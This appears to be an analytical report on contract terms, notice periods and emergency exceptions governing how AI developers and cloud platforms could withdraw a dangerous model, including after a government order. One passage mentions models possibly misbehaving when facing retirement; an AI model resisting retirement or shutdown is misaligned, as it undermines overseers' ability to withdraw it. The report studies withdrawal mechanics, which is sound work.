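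In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, citing its ban on using the service to build competing products. The contract gave Anthropic a clear basis for this, since it lists breaking that ban among the grounds for suspension.

Both cases show that Anthropic can act within days, even against a customer that objects publicly. They are weak evidence about withdrawing a model for safety reasons, because the developer would have to cut off thousands of customers at once. Many of those customers would have lawyers and signed contracts, and most would have done nothing to provoke the cutoff.

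### The clauses side by side

| Provider and document | Clause | Trigger | Notice | Is safety named? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Commercial Terms, June 2025 | Suspension (I.3) | Risk to the services, violation, legal ban, material rise in cost, or vendor's withdrawal | Reasonable efforts, no minimum | Only risk to the services |
| Same | Termination (I.2) | Any reason | 30 days | No |
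| Same | Termination (I.2) | Reasonable belief that the law forbids the service | Immediate, with notice | No |
| Anthropic, Service Specific Terms | Ending a restricted programme (G) | Anthropic's choice | As the programme terms require, if at all | No |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement, May 2025 | Suspension (8.2) | Legal requirement, violation or Security Emergency | Reasonable efforts; none where necessary | Yes, but only harm from customers' or their users' use |
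| Same | Modification (2.3) | Any update | Email if the service gets materially worse; no minimum | No |
| Same | Termination (11.2) | Uncured serious breach, insolvency or closure | 30 days to cure a breach | No |
| OpenAI, Business Terms, November 2023 (superseded) | Suspension or termination (8.2) | Legal requirement, repeated or serious violations, or credible risk of harm or liability | Reasonable efforts | Yes, whatever the cause |
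| Google, APIs Terms, November 2021 | Discontinuation or termination (8a) | Any reason | None | No, but the right is wide enough |
| Same | Suspension (3a) | Reasonable belief in a violation | None | No |
| xAI, Enterprise Customer Agreement, April 2025 | Suspension (5.3) | Material violation, suspected misuse or security concern, or protection of xAI's systems | None | Only security |
| Same | Termination (6.2) | No order in effect; otherwise uncured breach, insolvency or closure | 5 days with no order; 30 days to cure a breach | No |
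| SpaceXSI, Terms of Service, October 2026 | Blocking requests or answers, or other remedial action | Reasonable belief in a violation | None | No |

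## How much notice developers promise before retiring a model

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google promises no minimum for the stable models in its Gemini API. Only OpenAI's notice policy has an emergency exception for safety. All three companies publish these policies in their technical documentation, which they can edit without asking customers.

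### The published periods

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main models | 6 months | 60 days | None stated |
| Specialised variants and image models | 3 months | 60 days | None stated |
| Preview models | As little as 2 weeks | No separate period | 2 weeks |
| Emergency exception | "Safety or compliance concerns" | None | None, but the contract allows discontinuation at any time |
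| Who decides that it applies | Not stated, so presumably OpenAI | – | – |

OpenAI promises three months' notice for versions of a model adapted to one purpose, such as the Codex models for programming. A copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* from August 2026 does not include image models in this class, but OpenAI had added them by 18 November. On 10 November, it gave its image model gpt-image-2 three months' notice. Older image models deprecated in June had received six months' notice.

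Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring "publicly released models", so a model offered only to selected customers is probably not covered. It also gives each current model a tentative earliest retirement date, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API. Customers on cloud platforms have to check the retirement dates themselves, and some platforms set their own.

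Google promises two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model. It also offers names, such as "gemini-flash-latest", that always point to the newest version of a model. Google promises to email customers two weeks before it changes the version behind one of these names. In July 2026 it limited the email promise to changes that could break customers' software, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation.

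### Who decides that there is an emergency

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". A government order would count as a compliance concern, and the safety exception also lets OpenAI act before any government does, which the frameworks and contracts discussed so far mostly leave open. OpenAI does not say who decides, how severe the danger must be, or whether it will tell customers the reason.

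A customer could still contest the word "require" by arguing that the danger did not require a faster retirement if a filter could have made the model safe. OpenAI would be in a better position if, before the shutdown, it had recorded which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work in time.

In August OpenAI also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when it retired a model early for safety or compliance, but it had removed that sentence by November. Under the August wording, a customer cut off without warning could ask why OpenAI had not given a day's notice, or an hour's. Without it, OpenAI can more easily defend withdrawing a model within hours, and customers have less protection.

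Anthropic's 60-day notice policy has no exception for emergencies. It defines a retired model as one that is "no longer available for use", which would include a model withdrawn in an emergency. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the 60 days apply only to planned retirements, not to emergency shutdowns, particularly temporary ones, but it could make this clear by adding a sentence to the page. It had not done so by 3 December 2026, nearly six months after it withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a government order. On that date it listed both models as active, with retirement no sooner than June 2027, and did not mention the interruption.

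Google hardly needs an exception, because it has promised no notice for stable models and its API terms let it discontinue anything. Withdrawing a preview model within hours would break Google's promise of two weeks' notice, and it would have to rely on its contract.

### Whether the documentation binds the company

A notice period is enforceable only if it is part of the contract or the customer has another legal claim to it. The November 2020 version of Google's API terms, since updated, made "terms within the accompanying API documentation" part of the agreement. Under that wording, a customer could claim the two weeks' notice promised for a preview model. Google would cite its right to discontinue an API at any time, and the customer would reply that a specific promise should override a general right. OpenAI's customers can cite its warranty about the documentation. Anthropic's contract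 does not list its notice page.

For a safety withdrawal, whether a developer's deprecation page is binding matters much less to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI's notice period comes with an exception. If Anthropic's page is binding, customers get 60 days' notice with no exception. Anthropic could fix this by editing the page, without amending any contracts.

Companies edit their deprecation pages, sometimes heavily. In autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for all models except its little-used first ones, which got 60 days. It also gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. By October 2025, Anthropic had cut the notice period to 60 days for every publicly released model.

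In autumn 2024 Anthropic listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as active, promised six months' notice before retiring it, and guaranteed its availability until June 2025. Anthropic kept the guarantee, but when it announced the model's retirement in August 2025, it gave customers 76 days' notice, less than half of what it had promised when they were building on the model.

Google's treatment of Gemini 2.5 Pro was even harder to plan around. On 3 August 2026, Google removed the model's shutdown date from its documentation, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. On 18 September, Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users but told them that the models were "not deprecated" and would run "until further notice". Google gave that notice on 2 November, and from 1 December it sent all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to another model. The later dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which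 reproduces Google's announcements.

A company can make its promise firmer by putting it in the contract. Google Cloud does this for products such as Gemini Code Assist, a programming assistant whose terms of service set a minimum deprecation period. A customer that depends on one model could ask for a similar commitment in its order form. The developer should then insist on including the emergency exception there too, because an exception that appears only in the documentation may not limit a promise in a signed order.

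### What customers have received

| Model | Announced | Ended or due to end | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4o (later versions) and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
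| OpenAI gpt-5.5-cyber-preview | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 88 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
| Google Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None in the release notes |
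| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days |

Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement it announced in 2026, narrowly keeping its shorter promise.

OpenAI has given some models the notice it promised and others less. GPT-5 and o3 got the promised six months' notice, and the cyber preview got far more than two weeks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got 92 days. Under the six-month promise, they would have stayed in the API until mid-April 2027. The text-to-speech model tts-1, which is also not a preview, got 97 days.

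On 30 October a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the company was shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "without required notice". Nobody had replied by 23 November. In another thread, which had eight replies by then, a user asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a genuine replacement for its behaviour. OpenAI's table gives the dates and the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, but no reason for the shorter period. Three explanations are possible:

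- *OpenAI treated them as specialised variants.* The three-month class is open-ended, because OpenAI defines it by examples. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were main models, and OpenAI had given six months to the first version of GPT-4o and to GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of that family.
- *OpenAI used the emergency exception without saying so.* Its policy doesn't require an announcement. However, a company worried enough about a model's safety to cut its notice period would be unlikely to leave it running for another three months.
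- *OpenAI missed its own deadline.* It may have wanted the computing capacity back sooner, or someone may have applied the wrong period. This seems the likeliest explanation, though there is no direct evidence for it.

OpenAI did explain an earlier round of retirements in an April 2026 email, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. In a forum thread about the email, *Deprecation notice*, one user who had spent a great deal of time adapting older models replied that this was not a good enough reason. Another planned to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models.

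The GPT-4o case is a mildly encouraging sign that OpenAI could withdraw a dangerous model. OpenAI halved a published notice period for two well-known models and, despite complaints on its forum, had not changed the shutdown date by 18 November. But those customers still had three months to switch, so the case is weak evidence of how they would react to losing a model overnight.

### Google's automatic replacement

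Google has come closest to retiring a model overnight. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, a generally available model it had released eight weeks earlier, and began sending every request for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning, although the company may have emailed customers.

A developer could use the same mechanism in an emergency. Customers would keep getting answers even if they had never set up a fallback model or read the notice. The switch would also be better tested than most emergency plans, because the company would have used it many times in ordinary business.

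A replacement model may not accept the same requests, and it may cost more or respond more slowly. When Google redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, it warned of "breaking API changes", including settings that the new model no longer accepts, and it charged the new model's prices. Gemini 4 Argon's replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, accepts the same requests at the same rates, but according to Releasebot's copy of the notice, it may take longer to answer and use more tokens, the units of text by which Google bills.

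The second, more serious difficulty is that the replacement may also be dangerous. In these cases Google moved customers to a newer model or another current one. If the old model has dangerous capabilities, a newer and more capable model may well have them too. A safety fallback will often have to be an older or weaker model, or one with stronger safeguards, and the developer has to keep enough computing capacity free to run it for everyone. A developer that has just retired all its older models may have nothing suitable left in service.

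### Access after the shutdown date

OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests "through the standard API". A model can therefore be shut down under this definition and still run on dedicated capacity, which some developers may be able to arrange with OpenAI's sales team.

Dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running is a sensible service for a customer that needs another year, but in a safety withdrawal it would leave a dangerous model running for whoever paid for it. OpenAI's exception lets it shorten the notice period but does not specify what happens to dedicated capacity that a customer has already bought. Unless the sales contract gives OpenAI the right to stop the service, the customer could argue that it paid so that a shutdown would not affect it. OpenAI would need to write a safety exception into each of these contracts and keep a list of them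 that emergency staff can find at any hour. It should also refuse to sell such capacity for a model it has withdrawn as dangerous.

A retired model can also remain in use through fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data. OpenAI now shuts these down together with the model they are based on, but it did not always do so. It shut down one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but scheduled its fine-tuned versions to run until October 2026, according to a user's list in the *Deprecation notice* thread. A fine-tuned version can keep the dangerous ability of the original, so an emergency order has to cover it by name.

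Model names can also cause problems. The same user pointed out that OpenAI's April email listed "gpt-4-turbo", which points to a particular version of the model, but not the version itself. OpenAI also had to correct the email because it wrongly included a model that was staying. Six months' notice leaves time to fix such mistakes. In an emergency, omitting a name may leave the model available, and listing the wrong one cuts off customers unnecessarily.

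A developer can also retire a model from one of its own products and keep it in another, so a retirement announcement may not cover every product. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept it in the API, where it is due to run until April 2027. It likewise left the API unchanged when it announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

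Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, but customers still lose access when a model is retired. Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, whereas storing weights is cheap.

Anthropic gives several reasons for limiting the harm of retiring models: some users value a particular model, researchers lose the ability to study it, and the company sees risks to safety and to the models' welfare. It wants to handle retirements in ways that models are less likely to find concerning, hoping that they will then misbehave less when they face one. There is little time to arrange this when a model is withdrawn within hours.

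Preserving a model's weights is mostly an advantage when a developer withdraws it for safety reasons. The developer has less reason to hesitate, even if the evidence of danger is still incomplete, because it can restore the model to customers if the alarm proves false. Its researchers can also keep examining the model to find out what went wrong and whether a new safeguard solves the problem.

The commitment also means that the dangerous model still exists. As long as Anthropic keeps the weights, they need the same protection from theft as before, even though the model no longer brings in revenue. Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again someday in some form. A model withdrawn for safety should not be restored along with the others, so the withdrawal order should record the reason and name the person who must approve any restoration.

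## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise customers about model availability

Customers who use Claude or GPT through a cloud company depend on that company's promises as well as the developer's. In the general agreement that covers everything it sells, the cloud company typically promises a year's notice before ending a service. In its separate lifecycle rules for AI models, it promises less notice, often six months or 60 days. In practice, cloud companies follow the lifecycle rules.

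Most of these documents let the company act faster in urgent cases, but they describe urgency differently, and hardly any mention safety. The clearest safety exception covers one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Amazon Bedrock.

### Amazon Bedrock

AWS keeps a model that it launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026 available for at least 12 months, and gives at least six months' notice before retiring it. For newer models, AWS lists on the model card, a page that describes the model, a date before which it will not retire the model and a notice period, which is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. Once the notice period begins, new customers cannot adopt the model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. AWS does not move customers to a replacement.

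The new Bedrock rules contain no emergency exception for most models. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows the terms that apply to it on OpenAI's own API, including the notice period and the exception for safety or compliance. Bedrock sets no separate minimum period for it, so if OpenAI shortened the notice for safety reasons, Bedrock customers could not hold AWS to a longer one.

Other developers could ask AWS for the same arrangement. Until they get it, the safety exception for GPT-6.1 Sol slightly weakens their position, because a customer who loses Claude without notice can point out that AWS could have written the same exception for Claude.

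In its general customer agreement of June 2026, AWS (2026) promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material functionality of a generally available service that the customer is using. This promise probably does not cover Claude. The agreement excludes "Third-Party Content" from its definition of services, and in its service terms AWS (2026) puts other companies' models on Bedrock in that category. A customer could reasonably argue that Bedrock itself is a service and that access to Claude is a material part of it. But the definition is specific, and AWS would be unlikely to publish 45-day notice periods if it thought it owed customers 12 months.

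The 12 months matter more for Amazon's own Nova models, which the service terms list among AWS's AI services. For these models, AWS promises more in the agreement than in its lifecycle rules. The agreement should prevail, since it doesn't incorporate the lifecycle page. AWS could still argue that retiring one version of Nova while keeping a newer one removes nothing material.

#### Whether harm to outsiders counts

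AWS may give less than 12 months' notice if it has to discontinue something to "address an emergency, or risk of harm to the Services or AWS", to comply with the law, or to deal with an intellectual property dispute. It must still give as much notice as is reasonably practicable.

Suppose Amazon discovers that a Nova model gives substantial help to people trying to build a biological weapon. The danger would be to third parties rather than to AWS or its services, and the notice clause doesn't mention third parties. The suspension clause in the same agreement does, allowing AWS to suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to "any third party". A customer's lawyer would argue that AWS left third parties out of the notice clause on purpose.

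AWS has two good replies. The comma separates "an emergency" from the harm to AWS, so any emergency should qualify, and most people would call this an emergency. AWS could also argue that it would be harmed, because an attack planned with a model on its servers would bring lawsuits and damage its reputation. AWS would probably win, but it could avoid the dispute by adding "or third parties" to the clause. Changes to its standard agreement take effect as soon as it posts them.

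#### Models that other companies sell on Bedrock

AWS has broader power over Claude because its service terms apply the rules of AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software, to models that third parties sell on Bedrock. Under those rules, AWS may stop offering any listing without prior notice. It may also disable or remove a product that a customer has already bought if it reasonably determines that the product "may violate" its policies, other policies or the law.

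Ending a listing may not be enough for AWS to cut off existing users. If it were, AWS would not need the separate rule about products already bought. To be safe, AWS would want to identify a policy that the dangerous model may violate. That should not be hard, since "other policies" could include AWS's Responsible AI Policy and perhaps even the developer's own safety policy.

This power depends on who sells the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, while AWS itself sells the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Marketplace rules therefore apply to Claude but apparently not to Qwen.

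Because Anthropic is the seller, customers who use Claude on Bedrock accept a version of Anthropic's commercial terms, dated 18 August 2025, and so have contracts with both Anthropic and AWS. Anthropic may suspend them on the same grounds as customers of its own API, and those grounds have the same gap concerning public danger. However, Anthropic has to rely on AWS to carry out the suspension.

AWS's rights to end the whole agreement are of little use for withdrawing one model, because ending it would close the customer's entire account, including databases and websites. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which covers more than binding orders. It may also terminate if a technology partner requires it to change how it provides that partner's technology.

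### Microsoft Foundry

Under its lifecycle policy for Foundry, Microsoft retires a model 18 months after launch and promises customers at least 60 days' notice. The policy also allows an "emergency retirement" for compliance or security issues. AWS's lifecycle rules have no such exception for most models.

The published dates do not always match the 18 months. In the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 run for 18 months from their version dates, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 run for only 12. Customers are safer planning around the date listed for their model, since the general rule could be off by six months.

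Microsoft's standard terms for Azure have long promised 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or removes a material feature, unless security, legal or system-performance reasons require it to move faster. As at AWS, this promise is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle rules. Microsoft can retire a model on 60 days' notice without breaking the promise only if a single model is neither a service nor a material feature, which customers who built a product on one version of GPT may dispute.

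The Azure promise also excludes previews. In June, these included every Claude model on Microsoft's schedule, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The schedule separates models that Azure sells, including OpenAI's, from those that partners sell through Azure Marketplace, and Claude is in the partner group. Each Claude model had a retirement date, but a customer who lost one early would have had few commitments from Microsoft to rely on and would have had to seek a remedy from Anthropic, which operates Claude on Foundry.

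Fine-tuned versions of a model stay available longer than the base model. Microsoft's schedule retires GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 but keeps fine-tuned versions running until 14 October 2027. The extra year helps customers in an ordinary retirement, but Microsoft would have to cancel it explicitly in an emergency.

### Google Cloud

Google's promise covers its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, along with the rest of its cloud. Google Cloud must notify customers at least 12 months before it discontinues a service or associated material functionality, unless it provides a materially similar replacement. The clause had the same wording in August 2020, apart from the numbering (Google Cloud, 2020). The company's summary of later changes, which runs to July 2026, mentions no new exception.

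The promise still allows Google to make changes needed to comply with the law, address a "material security risk", or avoid a "substantial economic or material technical burden". The economic exception may be the easiest to use because, like the cost ground in Anthropic's suspension clause, it would let Google cite the expense of keeping the model safe instead of arguing about whether a biological danger is a security risk.

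Google does not have to give such notice for products it has not yet made generally available, and these can include prominent models. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* list Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the preview models.

#### Whether the promise covers partner models

The general agreement does not make clear whether Claude or a Mistral model on Google's platform counts as one of Google's services. In February 2024 Google added a section called "Third Party-Models and Customer Models" to its service terms, and by May it had changed the title to "Separate Offerings and Customer Models". The new title is only weak evidence that Google regards a partner's model as separate from its own services.

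Google also gave customers less than 12 months' notice for several partner models. Notice for Claude 3 Haiku was six months, from 23 February to 23 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*. Customers also got six months for four other Claude models and two AI21 Labs models still in preview, but only 51 days for Mistral Nemo and 32 for Claude 3 Opus.

Google could argue that it kept the promise anyway, because newer Claude and Mistral models were materially similar replacements. We therefore can't tell from the record whether Google legally broke the promise. Based on that record, customers can realistically expect six months' notice in most cases and about a month at worst.

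The replacement rule may be of limited use when Google withdraws a model for safety reasons. A customer moved from a dangerous model to a much weaker one could deny that the two are materially similar, and Google would then need one of its other exceptions.

#### Google's power to suspend

Google has widened its right to suspend customers immediately. In 2020 it could do so if it believed that a customer's use might harm the services, the network or other customers. By July 2025 it could do so if it reasonably believed that suspension was needed to protect its services, its infrastructure, or other customers and their users, even if the harm did not come from the suspended customer's use.

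A clause in Google's terms lets it suspend part of a customer's use, so it could withdraw a single model. If a model started attacking other customers' systems, Google could suspend access to it even for a law firm that used it only to summarise leases. If the model could instead help someone make a biological virus, Google would have to argue that an epidemic would also endanger its other customers. That argument would be correct, but it would be an odd use of the clause, which Google seems to have written to protect its cloud.

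### "Safety", "emergency" and "security" as separate triggers

These exceptions overlap, but each has different conditions, so a dangerous model may not fall under all of them. Suppose a model is sold on all three platforms, and tests show that it gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. Nobody has misused it, no government has acted, and the available filters do not block that help.

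"Safety" fits this case best because it refers to harm to people, which does not have to be imminent or involve computers. If the model were GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI would have a good basis for withdrawing it from Bedrock as well as from its own API.

The word "emergency" in AWS's agreement mainly concerns how soon harm could occur. It fits if a novice could start using the model's help to cause harm tomorrow. If only a well-equipped laboratory could use that help, over a year or two, the eventual harm might be just as great, but a customer could fairly ask why AWS could not wait another month before withdrawing the model. A company that had already discussed the test results for six weeks would also struggle to explain why it could not give customers six hours' notice.

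Whether a threat counts as a "security" risk depends on its kind. Cloud companies mostly use the word for break-ins, stolen data and attacks on computer systems, and Google uses it elsewhere in its agreement for passwords and the protection of its services. A model that can break into company networks is clearly a security risk in this sense. Google and Microsoft could reasonably argue that the word also covers biological weapons, because they threaten public security and nothing confines the word to computers. A customer could reasonably respond that cloud companies mostly use it for computer security.

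Microsoft's and OpenAI's exceptions both include "compliance", which requires a rule to comply with. To rely on it before any government acts, either company would have to find a law that the model breaks or one that obliges the company to follow its own safety framework.

The table shows how each exception would apply to the biological case, to a model that can break into computer networks, and to a government order. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree with them.

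| Exception | Where it applies | Help with a biological weapon | Ability to break into networks | Binding government order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety or compliance | GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency, or risk of harm to AWS or its services | AWS's general agreement | Probably, if urgent | Yes, if AWS's systems are at risk; otherwise probably | Yes, under a separate exception for the law |
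| Compliance or security issues | Microsoft Foundry's lifecycle policy | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Material security risk | Google Cloud's general agreement | Arguable | Yes, if serious | Yes, under a separate exception for the law |
| None stated | Other models under Bedrock's new lifecycle rules | No | No | Only under the general agreement or general law |

Each cloud company will check the developer's finding against its own terms before it cuts off paying customers. If the developer reports only that the model is "unsafe", AWS must work out how urgent the danger is, and Microsoft and Google must work out whether it concerns security. The developer can save hours by covering both points in its first message.

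### One model, several end dates

Even an ordinary retirement rarely removes a model from every platform at once. AWS warns that its retirement dates may differ from the developer's and that, on Bedrock, "only the dates on the model card apply". The table compares dates on the developers' APIs with those on Google Cloud and in Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, which may since have changed.

| Model | End on the developer's API | End on the cloud platform | Difference |
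| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | Google Cloud: 1 August 2025 | Cloud 157 days earlier |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Microsoft Foundry: 14 October 2026 | Cloud 92 days earlier |
| OpenAI o3 | 11 December 2026 | Microsoft Foundry: 16 October 2026 | Cloud 56 days earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Microsoft Foundry: 19 October 2026 | Cloud 42 days earlier |
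| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | Microsoft Foundry: 15 May 2027 | Cloud 44 days later |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Microsoft Foundry: 6 February 2027 | Cloud 57 days later |

Neither Anthropic nor Google Cloud consistently keeps Claude models available longer than the other. On 30 June 2025, both announced that they would retire Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic's own customers kept the model for five months longer than Google's. Google Cloud kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet until 19 February 2026, more than three months after Anthropic had stopped serving it. Anthropic gave its customers 76 days' notice of that retirement in August 2025, while Google Cloud gave 183 days.

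These gaps are an inconvenience when a model is just old, and a customer can even benefit by moving to the platform that keeps it longest. But if the model is dangerous, someone who loses access on the developer's API can try to get around the withdrawal by opening an account on a platform where the model still works.

In an ordinary retirement, AWS and Google close a model to new customers once they have announced its end, which partly blocks this route. In a sudden withdrawal, they would not have closed it beforehand. If the developer switched off only its own API on the Friday evening, Bedrock would still list the model as active, and new customers could sign up for it.

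## Whether a developer can make a cloud company remove its model

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published any contract that gives them the right to make a cloud company remove a model. Their agreements with the cloud companies may contain such a right, but most of those terms are confidential. Judging by what is public, Anthropic has a good claim to get Claude removed from Amazon's and Google's platforms, because it is the seller there. OpenAI's position on Microsoft's Azure looks weaker, because Microsoft has its own licence to OpenAI's models through 2032.

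### Who can act alone

| Arrangement | Example | Who can stop the model without the other's consent | What the other company can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer runs the service on rented machines | Claude in Microsoft Foundry | The developer | The cloud company can also stop it, by cutting off the login or the machines |
| The cloud company runs the weights, and the developer is the seller | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | The developer can end its own contracts with customers, but needs the cloud company to switch the model off |
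| The cloud company runs the weights and sells the model under its own name | Alibaba's Qwen on Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | The developer can only ask, unless the upstream agreement gives it more |
| The cloud company also holds a lasting licence to the technology | OpenAI's models on Azure | The cloud company | The developer can only ask, unless the licence has an exception |

The table shows who has practical control. A cloud company that can stop a model may still owe the developer compensation for doing so.

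A licence matters most when the two companies disagree. If a developer ends its distribution agreement with a cloud company that has no other right to the model, the cloud company loses permission to run the weights, and the developer can ask a court to stop it. Even an emergency hearing could take days, but few large companies would want to defend running someone else's dangerous model without permission. A cloud company with a lasting licence could argue that it still has permission.

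### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave it exclusive access to OpenAI's models until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI can do most of what people can. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if a panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

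Microsoft and OpenAI revised the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's "models and products" would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company. It will also pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Directions on Microsoft concludes from this that the AGI condition no longer applies.

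"Non-exclusive" means only that OpenAI can license the models to other companies as well as Microsoft. It does not give OpenAI the right to take them back. Customers can now buy a GPT model from Amazon, but Microsoft's right to run the same model is no weaker than before.

The companies did not say in the April announcement whether OpenAI can require Microsoft to remove a model. The full agreement may let OpenAI recall a particular version, or may make the licence depend on safety conditions. If it does neither, Microsoft could in principle keep a GPT model running on Azure until the end of 2032 over OpenAI's objections.

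In practice, OpenAI would have some good arguments for removal. The licence lets Microsoft use the model but doesn't oblige Microsoft to sell it, so it need not stop Microsoft from agreeing to remove it. Microsoft could also point its customers to the emergency exception in its lifecycle policy. Once OpenAI had warned Microsoft in writing that a model was dangerous, Microsoft would find it hard to claim it hadn't known of the danger if someone later used the model to cause harm.

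Microsoft might still suspect OpenAI's motives. It no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, so when customers leave Azure, most of the direct loss probably falls on Microsoft. OpenAI could gain if those customers moved to its own API. If OpenAI asked Microsoft to remove a model from Azure but kept selling it elsewhere, the request would look like an attempt to take Microsoft's customers. It might also conflict with the spirit of OpenAI's promise to ship its products first on Azure, although that promise concerns launches rather than how long a model stays. OpenAI would be more convincing if it had already shut down the model on its own API.

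OpenAI would also have to specify what it wanted removed. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own software, including its Copilot assistants. If Microsoft took a model out of the Azure catalogue but left it in Copilot, office workers could still use it without knowing which model Copilot was running.

OpenAI seems to have more control over removal with AWS, a newer distributor, than with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. AWS applies OpenAI's own notice period and safety exception to GPT-6.1 Sol on Amazon Bedrock. AWS would have been rash to accept those terms without a matching agreement on when OpenAI can end access, so OpenAI can probably require AWS to remove the model. That is an inference from what AWS tells customers, and it doesn't establish how quickly AWS must act.

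### Anthropic's position on Amazon and Google

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it said that it contracts directly with customers who buy Claude through a cloud platform and pays the cloud company a fee, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). A seller can normally decide to stop selling, so this arrangement supports the view that Anthropic can have a model taken off the platform.

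Anthropic's accounts offer further, weaker support. Anthropic counts the full price a cloud customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, as described in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It justifies this by saying that it is the "principal" in the sale, responsible for the price and for delivering the service. OpenAI has told investors and employees that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article based on Reuters reporting.

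If Anthropic is responsible for delivering Claude, it probably has some say in ending delivery. But a company could be the principal for accounting purposes and still have promised Amazon to leave a model in place for a year.

Anthropic may well have promised AWS not to withdraw its models early. AWS commits to keeping each model on Bedrock for a minimum period, which would be a large risk if the developer could pull the model sooner. AWS's contracts with developers therefore probably contain notice periods similar to those it gives customers. If so, Anthropic would need an emergency exception in its contract with AWS as well as in its own terms for customers. AWS's terms for Bedrock customers contain no such exception for Claude, which may mean that its contract with Anthropic has none either.

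The same reasoning applies less strongly to Google, which gave customers only 32 days' notice before it retired Claude 3 Opus. Any minimum period it obtained from Anthropic must therefore have been flexible or already over.

In the only precedent, in June 2026, Amazon cut off two Claude models at Anthropic's request, but a government order had prompted that request. This shows that Amazon can remove a model quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that Amazon would do so if Anthropic alone had concluded that the model was dangerous.

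If Amazon refused, Anthropic could tell every company using the model on Bedrock that it was suspending their permission to do so. Most legal departments would take that seriously. However, Anthropic's standard terms don't clearly allow suspension on public-safety grounds. Anyone who ignored the notice could also still use the model, and the people Anthropic most wanted to stop would be the least likely to comply.

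### What Anthropic disclosed when it went public

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish some of their important contracts. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists them by type. They include five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, and even two office leases. None of the listed types is an agreement to distribute Claude through a cloud platform.

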